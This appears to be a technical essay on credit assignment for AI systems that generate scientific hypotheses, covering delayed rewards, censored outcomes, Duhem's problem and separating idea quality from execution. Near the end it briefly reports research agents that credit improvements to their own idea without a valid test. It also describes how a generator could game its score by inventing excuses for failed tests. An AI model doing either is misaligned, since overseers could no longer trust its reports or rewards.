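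The table gives the number of episodes, or complete attempts, that each method needed, averaged over 100 trials. Q-learning, used here with eligibility traces, is a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action. The original caption refers to a different task, a grid world, but the surrounding text and the three methods match The Choice.

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
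|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

As the delay grew, RUDDER needed hardly any more attempts, while the other two methods needed several times as many. These figures do not support Arjona-Medina and colleagues' description of RUDDER's advantage as exponential in the delay. Exponential growth would have multiplied Q-learning's attempts by the same factor for every ten extra steps, but the factor was 2.6 between delays of 10 and 20 and only 1.5 between delays of 30 and 40. The Monte Carlo results also varied so much between trials that at a delay of 35 their standard deviation was larger than their average.

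RUDDER trains a network to predict the final return from the sequence of states and actions so far. The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. If $\hat{G}_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the reward for that step becomes $\hat{G}_t - \hat{G}_{t-1}$, the amount by which the step changed the prediction. A final correction makes the rewards add up to the actual return. Because each attempt's total stays the same, the best policy under the new rewards is also the best under the old ones.

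For the protein hypothesis, a perfect predictor would predict 0.04 at the proposal, 0.10 after the assay and 0.20 after the replication. If the trial succeeds, the proposal receives 0.04, the assay 0.06, the replication 0.10 and the trial 0.80, which add up to 1. If the trial fails, the trial receives −0.20 instead and the total is 0. With such a predictor, the learner can judge a proposal by its immediate reward of 0.04, without noise from the trial's outcome.

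However, the predictor has to learn from complete attempts. It can assign 0.04 on the day of the proposal only if it has already seen the outcomes of many similar hypotheses. RUDDER therefore makes better use of outcomes that have arrived, but somebody still has to wait for the first ones. It also needed over 3,500 complete attempts to learn a choice between two options. A laboratory that tests 50 hypotheses a year would take more than 70 years to supply that many. A language model would start with far more knowledge than RUDDER did, so the comparison is only a rough warning about how much data these methods need.

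RUDDER's advantage was also smaller on more complicated tasks. Across 52 Atari video games, its final average score was higher than the standard method's on 29 and lower on 23, although it did considerably better on four games chosen for their delayed rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues caution that the network has trouble with very long sequences and that its prediction errors can create false rewards.

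Later researchers have tried to make the division easier to learn. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu et al., 2023) cuts each attempt in two at a random point and trains a network so that its scores for the two parts add up to the final reward. Splitting a reward between two parts is easier than splitting it among hundreds of steps, and each attempt can be cut in many places. In the paper's tests on simulated robots and mazes, this method learned faster than earlier ones, including RUDDER's approach.

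Work on language-model agents has since applied the idea to text. Zhang's survey, which runs to July 2026, found 56 papers with new methods of credit assignment for language models. One of these methods, RED, estimates how much each token contributed to a reward model's score. Another, SPA-RL, trains a small network to estimate how much progress each step made. ITPO, from March 2026, derives a reward for each turn from changes in the model's own probabilities, without training a separate predictor. Zhang reports that it performs about as well as trained predictors with much less computation. Other 2026 methods work backward from a known outcome to estimate which turns mattered.

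Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, found the same trend across 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. A single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers replace it with signals for each step. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share a mistaken idea of progress, which the evaluation would then fail to reveal. They also define a long task by its number of steps, so an agent that learns well from a hundred steps of programming doesn't show that it can learn from a result that takes ten years.

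### Delay and regret

Regret measures how much reward a learner loses while it is still learning. It is the total from always choosing the best single option, minus the total the learner collected. In the simplest setting, the bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. For a generator, the options might be ten broad kinds of hypothesis.

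Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the cost of delay depends on whether the world stays the same. In a stochastic problem, each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial problem, the rewards can follow any sequence, including one that an opponent designed to mislead the learner. If $R'(n)$ is the regret bound after $n$ choices without delay, and $G$ is the largest number of outcomes that are pending at once, their bounds with delay are:

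- stochastic: $R(n) \le R'(n) + O(G)$
- adversarial: $R(n) \le (1+G)\,R'\!\left(\dfrac{n}{1+G}\right)$, with the expected value of $G$ if delays are random

Delay adds to regret in the stochastic case and multiplies the regret bound in the adversarial case. Regret without delay typically grows with $\sqrt{n}$, and the adversarial bound with delay is $\sqrt{1+G}$ times as large. Suppose a generator proposes 100 hypotheses a year and each takes ten years to test, so that 1,000 are pending ($G = 1{,}000$). In the stochastic case, the delay adds regret in proportion to 1,000 poorly chosen hypotheses, and this amount doesn't grow however long the generator runs. In the adversarial case, the regret bound is about 32 times as high throughout.

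The adversarial bound comes from running multiple copies of the algorithm. For each choice, the learner uses a copy that is not waiting for a result, and creates a new one if all the others are waiting. With 1,000 outcomes pending, there are 1,001 copies, and each learns from only about a thousandth of the results. In a stochastic problem, the learner does not need separate copies, because late evidence about a fixed success rate is as good as early evidence.

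Later research improved the adversarial bound. In *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) give the best possible rate as $\sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{D}$, where $K$ is the number of options, $T$ the number of choices and $D$ the sum of all the delays. The delay now has its own term, but in the adversarial case that term grows with each new delayed choice. With ten options and a constant delay of 1,000 choices, the bound is about 11 times as high as without delay, compared with 32 times under the older formula.

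Their algorithm comes close to the best rate in both settings without advance information about which one applies. It starts on the assumption that the success rates are fixed, checks this against the results, and switches to a more cautious method if the two don't match. It also keeps trying rejected options, though less and less often, in case one has improved. A hypothesis generator could reasonably retry abandoned lines of research in the same way.

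Research falls between the two settings. Nobody arranges experimental results to mislead the generator, and whether a protein drives a disease does not change from year to year. But the success rate for a kind of hypothesis changes as other groups test the most promising ones or invent better ways to test them. The harm from delay stays small and additive only as long as the old success rate still applies.

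### Pending ideas are not failures

Suppose a generator proposed 100 hypotheses five years ago, and 20 have been validated so far, while the other 80 have no reported result. Counting those 80 as failures gives a success rate of 20 percent, which is too low if some successes take longer than five years.

The correction is to divide by the share of eventual successes that should be visible by now. If $F(t)$ is the probability that a successful hypothesis is validated within $t$ years, and $k$ of $n$ hypotheses have been validated after $t$ years, the estimated success rate is

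$$\hat{p} = \frac{k/n}{F(t)}$$

A common assumption is that delays are exponential, meaning that a success that has not yet appeared has the same chance of appearing in the next year however long it has already taken. With a mean delay of $m$ years, $F(t) = 1 - e^{-t/m}$. If the mean is ten years, 39 percent of eventual successes are visible after five, so 20 visible successes imply a total of about 20/0.39, or 51, and 31 of the 80 silent hypotheses should still succeed. Even if the assumed delay is exactly right, chance alone gives the estimate of 51 a standard error of about 10.

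The assumed delay matters even more:

| Assumed delay of successes | Visible after 5 years | Estimated successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 5 years | 63% | 32 |
| Exponential, mean 10 years | 39% | 51 |
| At least 3 years, then exponential, mean 10 years in total | 25% | 80 |
| Exponential, mean 20 years | 22% | 90 |

Two of these rows have the same mean delay of ten years, but one gives 51 successes and the other 80. For medicine, a delay with some minimum is more realistic than an exponential one, which puts more successes in the first year than in any other. That is impossible for a drug that needs years of trials.

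Waiting longer is a slow way to find out which assumption is right. By year ten, the three exponential delays predict totals of about 27, 32 and 36 validated hypotheses, and chance could easily move any of these by three. The best evidence about delays comes from older hypotheses with known outcomes, but delays may have changed since then. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023) describes a bandit model by Vernade and colleagues for partly observed outcomes. The model assumes that the distribution of delays is already known, but in a new field of research it may not be.

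The example also assumes that failures are never announced. If they were, and took as long as successes, about 19 of the 80 hypotheses would have been announced as failures by year five. The generator could then estimate the success rate from the 39 settled cases alone, and 20 out of 39 gives the correct rate of 51 percent. But if failures take longer to appear than successes, as the evidence from medicine suggests they do, the settled cases would contain too many successes and the estimate would be too high.

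Treating pending hypotheses as failures also distorts what a generator learns to propose. Suppose two kinds of hypothesis both succeed half the time, but the mean delay is one year for the first and ten years for the second. After five years, the recorded success rate is almost 50 percent for the first kind and only 20 percent for the second. A generator trained on those figures would learn to avoid the slower kind, even though it is just as likely to be right.

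An engineer can correct the training signal by giving each validated hypothesis a reward of $1/F(t)$ instead of 1, where $t$ is the time since it was proposed and $F(t)$ is the fraction of eventual validations expected by then. With a ten-year mean delay, each success at five years counts as 2.5, which makes up for those still to come. At one year, each counts as 10.5, so a few lucky early results could dominate the training. It is safer to give very recent hypotheses less influence until more of their results are in.

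Arjona-Medina and colleagues faced the same problem in their grid-world experiments, where they stopped some runs that had not solved the task after 100 million episodes. They treated each of these runs as right-censored, meaning that its true learning time was known only to exceed the limit, and fitted a distribution to the finished and unfinished runs together. Counting the unfinished runs as finished at the limit would have made the slow methods look faster than they were. A pending hypothesis is censored in the same sense, except that it may never succeed.

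### Outcomes for an outdated model

By the time a result arrives, the model that proposed the hypothesis may no longer be in use. If a company replaces its model once a year, a result that takes 22 years arrives 22 versions later. The new model makes different proposals, so the average success of the old proposals is not a good estimate of how well the new model's will do.

Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each old result a weight. If the old model proposed hypothesis $h$ with probability $\pi_{\text{old}}(h)$ and the new one would propose it with probability $\pi_{\text{new}}(h)$, the new model's expected reward is

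$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}[R(h)] = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(h)}\,R(h)\right]$$

Suppose 80 percent of the old model's proposals were enzymes and 20 percent were receptors, and that 5 percent of the enzymes and 10 percent of the receptors succeeded. Its overall success rate was 6 percent. If the new model proposes 40 percent enzymes and 60 percent receptors, each enzyme result gets a weight of 0.5 and each receptor result a weight of 3. The corrected estimate for the new model is 8 percent.

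The method provides no information about kinds of hypotheses that the old model never proposed. It also becomes unstable for long texts, because the weight for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model gives each token in a 500-token hypothesis a probability 1 percent higher than the old model did, the weight is about 145. If each probability is 1 percent lower, the weight is less than 0.01. Zhang's SORL method reduces this problem by calculating weights for whole turns and limiting the influence of unreliable updates. Any such method needs the old model's probabilities, so engineers should store them with each hypothesis when it is proposed.

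The same reward $R(h)$ appears on both sides of the formula, so the correction assumes that a hypothesis would do as well today as it did then. Suppose other groups have meanwhile tested the most promising receptors, and only 4 percent of the remaining ones succeed. The new model's true success rate is then 4.4 percent, but the reweighted data still give 8 percent. No weights based on the two models' probabilities can reveal the change, because it happened in the field.

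A value model can become outdated in a similar way. Pignatelli and colleagues note that a change of policy changes the correct values, but the value estimate receives no information about the change. If an older generator's hypotheses had a 10 percent chance of success after passing an assay, a newer generator's hypotheses might pass the same assay just as often but succeed less often afterward. The value model would keep predicting 10 percent until enough of the newer hypotheses had finished their trials.

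Old results keep some of their value. A trial that succeeds in 2048 is still good evidence that the protein drives the disease, whichever model proposed it. It is weaker evidence that the generator in use in 2048 should propose similar proteins, because other laboratories may have tested the best of them by then.

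## Whether a failed test counts against the hypothesis or the test

The clinical trial in the protein example could fail after years of waiting even if the hypothesis that the protein drives the disease is true. For the trial to succeed, the drug must also reach the diseased tissue, bind to the protein there and block enough of its activity. The patients must be at a stage when blocking the protein can still help them, and the trial must measure something that changes when they get better. Each of these is an auxiliary assumption, a claim other than the hypothesis that must hold for the test to give the predicted result. A failure would suggest that the hypothesis or at least one auxiliary assumption is false, but it would not show which.

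The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early 20th century that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups. In *How to never be wrong* (2018), the psychologist Gershman quotes Duhem's conclusion that when the prediction fails, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed", and calls this a credit assignment problem. The problem is structural because the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions jointly produce a single prediction. Giving a reward of 0 for every failed test counts each failure against the hypothesis, even when an auxiliary assumption is wrong.

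*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds more mundane explanations for a failed test: a broken instrument, a contaminated sample, a mistaken analysis, or a rare result that occurred by chance even though the hypothesis was true. It recommends that an AI scientist diagnose the cause rather than treat every discrepancy as a refutation or every failed experiment as a technical problem.

### Neptune and Vulcan

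Astronomers in the 19th century faced Duhem's problem twice with Newton's theory of gravity. The theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, but the prediction also relied on the auxiliary assumption that astronomers knew of every body large enough to disturb the planet. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently blamed that assumption and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, working in Berlin, searched near Le Verrier's position and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of it.

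Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, as its closest point to the Sun shifted too fast. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, between Mercury and the Sun, and an amateur astronomer reported seeing it that year. Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Other astronomers reported sightings too, but nobody could confirm them, and Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced that Vulcan existed. This time the fault was in Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's motion precisely, without an extra planet.

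No fixed policy gives the right answer for both Uranus and Mercury. Astronomers who always blamed the theory would have given up Newton's theory of gravity when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and those who always blamed an auxiliary assumption would have kept looking for Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit. Past success didn't help them choose either, because the discovery of Neptune was one of the best reasons to expect Vulcan.

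Astronomers could test the auxiliary assumption separately by searching the sky for the planet. This settled the Neptune case in one night but worked much less well for Vulcan. A failed search for Vulcan could mean either that there was no planet or that the Sun's glare had hidden it, so the Duhem problem applied to the search too.

### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Probability theory can divide the blame for a failed test between the hypothesis and the test. Suppose that a hypothesis has a 0.3 chance of being true and that, independently, its test has a 0.6 chance of being competent, meaning that all the auxiliary assumptions hold. If the hypothesis is true and the test is competent, the test fails with probability 0.1. Otherwise, it fails with probability 0.9. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such hypotheses.

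| Hypothesis | Test | Number | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Competent | 180 | 18 |
| True | Flawed | 120 | 108 |
| False | Competent | 420 | 378 |
| False | Flawed | 280 | 252 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 756 |

Of the 756 failures, 126 involve a true hypothesis. A failure therefore lowers the chance that the hypothesis is true from 0.3 to 126/756, or 0.17. The test was competent in 396 of the failures, so a failure lowers the chance that the test was competent from 0.6 to 0.52.

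If the laboratory had checked its equipment, reagents and dose so thoroughly that the chance of a competent test was 0.95 beforehand, the same failure would lower the probability of the hypothesis to 0.06. Checking the execution makes a failure more informative because a faulty test becomes a less likely explanation.

The check can also come after the failure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that the best next step may be a quality-control experiment instead of another direct test of the theory. In the example, if the check shows that the test was competent, the probability of the hypothesis falls from 0.17 to 0.05. If it shows that the test was flawed, the probability returns to 0.3, its value before the test.

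Repeating the test with the same equipment is much less informative than repeating it in a different laboratory, because any flaw in the equipment would still be there. A second failure with the same equipment lowers the probability of the hypothesis only from 0.17 to 0.15. A second failure in a different laboratory, with its own independent 0.6 chance of competence, would lower it to 0.09.

### Dorling's answer

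In that example, the test is very likely to fail if the hypothesis is false. The philosopher Jon Dorling studied a case in which the result was as hard to explain with rival theories as with the theory being tested.

Astronomers had observed that the Moon was gradually speeding up in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and scientists regarded the agreement as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected theory no longer matched the observations. Scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment. They blamed the auxiliary assumption that nothing, such as friction from the tides, was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. (If the Earth turns more slowly, the days get longer and the Moon appears to speed up.)

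The same observations had counted heavily for the theory and then hardly at all against it. This looks like bias, but Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that it was rational. Let $T$ be the theory, $A$ the auxiliary assumption and $E$ the result that contradicts them. Dorling's formula, written with odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false), is

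$$\text{odds}(T \mid E) = \frac{\text{odds}(T)}{1 + r \cdot \text{odds}(A)}$$

Here $r$ measures how well the rivals of $T$ can explain the result while keeping $A$. Dorling put it at 1/50 because most serious rivals to Newton's theory also predicted no long-term speeding up, and the others tended to predict far too much.

Dorling gave the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6, which are odds of 9 and 1.5. The failure reduces the theory's odds from 9 to 9/1.03, or about 8.74, which is a probability of 0.897. The auxiliary assumption falls to 0.003. Dorling also tried other starting points with the same $r$:

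| Theory before | Auxiliary before | Theory after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.067 |

In the last row, the auxiliary assumption starts out much more probable than the theory but still gets nearly all the blame. Dorling concluded that the division of blame depends less on which claim was more probable at the start than on how well the alternatives explain the result.

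If the rivals explain the result easily, the theory's probability falls further. With $r = 1$, the first row would end at 0.78 for the theory and 0.13 for the auxiliary assumption. Dorling thought this was the usual situation in the social sciences, where plausible alternative theories are easy to find. It is also usual for drug hypotheses, because the obvious rival to "this protein drives the disease" is that it doesn't, which predicts a failed trial. The Moon example therefore doesn't excuse a hypothesis generator's failures.

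Dorling was right about what the division of blame depends on, but the value of $r$ is hard to know. With his figures, the blame falls on the right claim in the case of the Moon, since the tides do slow the Earth's rotation, but with similar figures it would have fallen on the wrong one in the case of Mercury. In 1859 no established rival to Newton's theory explained Mercury's orbit, so $r$ would have looked tiny, and the calculation would have supported the existence of Vulcan. The correct rival did not appear until 1915. Dorling's estimate sets aside some probability for unknown theories, but nobody has a reliable way to decide how much.

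### Strevens's alternative and its limits

The philosopher Michael Strevens objected in 2001 that the standard Bayesian solution to Duhem's problem assumes something that anyone who thinks the problem has no solution would reject. To reach 0.897, Dorling has to state in advance how well Newton's theory and its rivals would each explain the Moon's motion. Someone who doubts that evidence can bear on a theory separately from its auxiliary assumptions would not accept those numbers.

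Strevens proposed isolating one effect of the failed prediction, which is that it rules out the combination of $T$ and $A$. In the form that Gershman uses, the theory's new probability is

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{1 - P(A \mid T)}{1 - P(A \mid T)\,P(T)}\;P(T)$$

This calculation needs only the prior probability of the theory and that of the auxiliary assumption if the theory is true. With Dorling's values of 0.9 and 0.6, the theory's probability falls to 0.78 instead of 0.897. The calculation matches Dorling's own formula when $r = 1$. It also makes sense that the theory's probability falls further when scientists were more confident in the auxiliary assumption.

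Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that the simplification behind this formula is far stronger than it appears. It requires that the result bear on the theory only by ruling out the combination of the theory and the auxiliary assumption. $E$ must therefore be exactly as probable if the theory is false as if the theory is true and the auxiliary assumption is false. Dorling's figures for the Moon violate this condition because they make the observed motion less than half as probable in the first case as in the second.

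The Einstein–de Haas experiment, another of Dorling's examples, is a more extreme violation. It tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The result matched the prediction except for a factor of two that nobody could explain. Strevens's formula can only lower a theory's probability after a failed prediction, but physicists took the result as strong support for the theory, because an effect so close to the prediction would have been very unlikely if there were no such currents. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the factor of two.

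Fitelson and Waterman are therefore right that the formula is not a general solution. But Gershman says results that affect a theory in other ways are probably rare, and Strevens's condition is often reasonable for a plain pass or fail. In the worked example, a test fails with probability 0.9 whether the hypothesis is false or only the test is flawed. After a failure, Strevens's formula gives 0.15, close to the 0.17 from the full calculation. The two differ because the example also lets a competent test of a true hypothesis fail by chance. For results like that of Einstein and de Haas, recording only "failed" discards the most useful evidence.

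### Mayo's objection and separate tests

In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (1996) rejects the whole approach, arguing that it reconstructs a verdict after the fact without showing that the verdict is correct. Scientists who exchanged the roles of $T$ and $A$ in Dorling's calculation would reach the opposite conclusion, and the calculation does not show which scientists are right. She also questions the prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory, which leaves only 0.1 for all other theories, including those nobody has thought of yet.

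Mayo's strongest objection is that the figure of 0.003 implies near certainty that something was altering the Earth's apparent rotation, although the only new information was that a prediction had failed. In her view, the failure showed at most that there was not enough evidence to blame Newton's theory, and blaming the tides would require evidence about the tides themselves.

Mayo proposes testing each auxiliary assumption separately, with a test that would very probably reveal an error if there were one. Her example is the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers photographed stars near the Sun to check Einstein's prediction of how much the Sun bends their light. One set of results disagreed with the prediction, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. Eddington believed in Einstein's theory, which made his opponents more suspicious. According to Mayo, his argument rested on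 an analysis of the data that implicated the mirror, not on his opinion of Einstein.

Her later article *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997) argues more modestly that when such tests are inconclusive, they can still block a bad excuse, even if they cannot identify the real cause. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a related position, building on Karl Popper's view that theories earn support by surviving attempts to refute them. It argues that auxiliary assumptions can earn support in the same way, and that scientists can use that record when deciding what to blame for a failed test.

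Mayo's objection shows that Bayes's theorem alone can't identify whether the hypothesis or the test is at fault. The objection is weaker against using the theorem to combine evidence from other sources. A separate test of the equipment gives the probability of competence needed in the worked example, and people who disagree about the hypothesis can agree on that probability. The prior for the hypothesis can sometimes come from a past record too, such as the share of similar hypotheses that succeeded. No such record exists for a theory as unusual as general relativity, so her objection applies fully there.

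A training algorithm also needs a score in cases where Mayo would suspend judgment. She acknowledges that scientists won't always manage to run the tests they need. When they don't, a probability that stays close to its starting point can record that the answer is unknown.

Drug regulators already require evidence about the test. Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial in which a new drug fails to beat a placebo generally provides no direct evidence of its own assay sensitivity. The guidance notes that a trial can often include an established drug too. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial was able to detect a working drug, so the failure counts against the new one. If neither beats the placebo, the trial may have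 been unable to detect a working drug.

### How AI research agents assign blame

AI agents that run their own experiments can wrongly blame either the hypothesis or the test for a failure. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using such agents in mathematics and machine learning, warns that they often abandon a method when the code crashes. In one case, an agent concluded that a method "doesn't scale" after the program ran out of memory because it was storing a large matrix unnecessarily. Once the agent replaced the matrix, the method ran and clearly outperformed the baseline.

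*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* found the opposite mistake in failed runs by an agent using a small Gemini model. In about a quarter of the failures on each of two benchmarks, the agent noticed that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. A correction that only made agents slower to give up a hypothesis would make this problem worse.

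Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat failed experiments as a structural credit assignment problem in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*. After a failure, their system, SAGE, has to decide whether to change the hypothesis, the experimental design or the code. Runs that produce no measurements first go to a repair step. For other failures, a language model writes three to five explanations, each citing evidence from the run. A second model, instructed to be sceptical, scores how serious each problem is, and a fixed rule turns the highest-scoring explanation into an action.

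SAGE obtained relevant measurements on 11 of 12 research topics, compared with 5 for a version that wrote a single free-form reflection after each failure. Two of the simpler version's failures came from unrelated technical faults. Ma and colleagues measured whether experiments eventually produced usable numbers, but did not check SAGE's diagnoses against known causes. The result is therefore good evidence that SAGE repairs experiments better, but weak evidence that it correctly identifies why they failed.

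SAGE is not allowed to discard a hypothesis because of a weak or negative effect if a judging model is at least 60 percent confident that the run produced valid data. It refines the method instead, which helps preserve honest negative findings. This safeguard suits repairing an experiment, but it would be backwards as a rule for scoring hypotheses, because a valid negative result is the best reason to lower a score. SAGE discarded its hypothesis on only two topics, and both times it recorded the reason as a "phantom run". One of the two had no usable data.

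### When a pass comes from a flawed test

A successful prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, so the credit for a pass must be divided between the hypothesis and the test too. In the worked example, 244 of the 1,000 tests pass, and 174 of those involve a true hypothesis, so a pass raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 0.3 to 0.71. It also raises the probability that the test was competent from 0.6 to 0.84, because flawed tests in this example rarely pass.

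But some flaws make a test pass. Suppose a flawed test passes 90 percent of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true, perhaps because a contaminated sample always gives a positive signal. With every other number unchanged, a pass now raises the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.48, while a failure lowers it to 0.07. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing which result the likely flaws would produce, as well as the test's 0.6 chance of being competent.

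Clinical trials can have either kind of flaw. A trial meant to show that a new drug beats a placebo will usually fail if it is insensitive. A non-inferiority trial is meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. It can succeed even if it is insensitive, because two drugs will look alike if neither has any effect in the trial. The FDA guidance also warns that observers who know which patients received the drug may be quicker to notice improvement in them.

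Computational experiments can also pass for the wrong reason. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that changes its method, dataset and a training setting at once, then credits the improvement to its own idea. The agent has observed a difference without testing its hypothesis. The survey adds that agents now routinely calculate statistical significance but have no comparable way to decide whether the test was appropriate.

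*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) reports a set of measurements that met all ten accuracy criteria the agents had fixed in advance but failed independent experimental controls. The agents kept their verdict of "inconclusive" and changed how they took the measurements, without relaxing the criteria. This case from a single system shows that agents can recognize a doubtful pass, but not how often they do.

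A result can even be so good that it counts against the hypothesis. Dorling imagines a test of extrasensory perception in which the subject guesses a thousand playing cards without a mistake. Even believers think the ability is delicate and unreliable, so they would not expect a perfect score, and cheating would explain one much better.

### Scoring a hypothesis after a test

A reward could use the updated probability that a hypothesis is true instead of a bare 1 or 0. Let $h$ be that probability before the test and $c$ the probability that the test was competent. With the failure rates of the worked example, a failure lowers the score by

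$$\frac{0.8\,c\,h(1-h)}{0.9 - 0.8\,c\,h}$$

For a given hypothesis, this is close to proportional to $c$. The table shows the scores for a hypothesis that starts at 0.3.

| Chance that the test was competent | Score after a failure | Score after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.79 |

Failing a sound test removes most of a hypothesis's score. If the test was certainly flawed, the score stays the same and the hypothesis should return to pending.

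Using the updated probability as the reward also makes the reward depend less on which laboratory runs the test. If the reward were 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward for the same hypotheses would be 0.24 at a laboratory with a 0.6 chance of being competent and 0.33 at one with a 0.95 chance. The updated probabilities average 0.30 at both, which is the true success rate.

The averages are correct only because the prior is correct. If 40 percent of a generator's hypotheses were true and the scoring still started from 0.3, the average score at the weaker laboratory would be only 0.33. Engineers would need to keep revising the prior as results came in, or an improving generator would receive too little credit.

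The value of $c$ must come from evidence other than the result, such as calibration records or a control experiment. A judge that lowers $c$ because the test failed, and then applies the formula, counts the failure twice and penalizes the hypothesis too little. A generator that could influence $c$ could protect its score even more easily by learning to write convincing explanations of why each failed test was flawed. It is safer for the laboratory to choose the controls before the test and apply them whether the test passes or fails.

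## Measuring the quality of an idea apart from its execution

Two laboratories can test the same hypothesis competently and get different results. One may choose a better dose, recruit more suitable patients or write better analysis code. To reward the idea itself, engineers need to know how much of the result came from whoever tested it.

### One result with several causes

Statisticians handle this kind of problem by writing each result as a sum:

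$$Y_{ij} = \mu + I_i + E_j + (IE)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$Y_{ij}$ is the result when executor $j$ carries out idea $i$, and $\mu$ is the average over all ideas and executors. The idea effect $I_i$ is how much the idea raises or lowers results on average across executors. The executor effect $E_j$ is how much the executor raises or lowers results on average across ideas. The interaction $(IE)_{ij}$ is how much the particular pairing raises or lowers results beyond those two effects. For example, an idea that requires delicate surgery on mice will do better in a laboratory with a good surgeon than you would expect from the laboratory's general skill. The noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the part of the result that would change if the same executor carried out the same idea again.

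Suppose results average 5 on a ten-point scale and one idea scores 7. The extra 2 points could come from a good idea, a good executor, a good match between the two, or luck, and a single score can't show which. Testing more ideas once each, with a new executor every time, does not help, because each result adds two more unknowns, the quality of the idea and the skill of the executor.

Separating an idea's quality from its execution requires a crossed design, in which several executors carry out each idea and each executor carries out several ideas. To distinguish the effect of how well an executor suits an idea from noise, the same executor must also carry out the same idea more than once without learning from the first attempt. This is feasible with software agents, which can start afresh, but not with people, who remember their first attempt.

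The usual measure of how well a score reflects the idea is its reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between ideas. If $n$ different executors carry out each idea and researchers average the results, the reliability is

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + (\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_R^2)/n}$$

where $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance of the idea effects, $\sigma_E^2$ that of the executor effects, and $\sigma_R^2$ that of the interaction and noise together. Suppose these variances are 1, 1 and 2. One execution then has a reliability of 1/4, or 0.25, and four executions by different executors have a reliability of 1/1.75, or 0.57. Reaching 0.9 would take 27 executors per idea.

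If the reliability is 0.25, the best estimate for the idea that scored 7, or 2 points above average, is only 0.5 points above average. If four executors had averaged 7, the best estimate would be 1.14 points above average.

The executors have to be different, because if one laboratory repeats the idea four times, its own skill affects all four results equally. Assuming that the interaction and the noise each have a variance of 1, the four repetitions raise the reliability only from 0.25 to 0.31.

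### The cost in untested ideas

Every repeated execution uses resources that could have tested another idea. With 100 executions, a laboratory could test 100 ideas once each or 25 ideas four times each. The table shows the expected quality of the idea with the best average score, assuming the same variances and that all effects are normally distributed. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average idea.

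| Ideas tested | Executors per idea | Reliability | Expected quality of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.42 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.77 | 1.35 |

Assigning four executors to each tested idea is about the best choice here, even though it leaves 75 of the 100 ideas untested. If results depended much less on the executor and on luck, testing all 100 ideas once would be better.

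For comparing two sources of ideas, such as two generators, sampling more ideas is also better than executing each idea repeatedly, because the executors' effects largely cancel out across many ideas. With 100 executions per generator, the standard error of a generator's average score is 0.20 if each of 100 ideas gets one executor, and 0.26 if each of 25 ideas gets four. Data with one executor per idea can therefore be good evidence about a generator even when they are poor evidence about any one of its ideas.

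### How much results vary between executors

The variances in these examples are invented, but several groups have measured how much results vary when the question stays the same. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known study in which 29 teams analysed the same data to see whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

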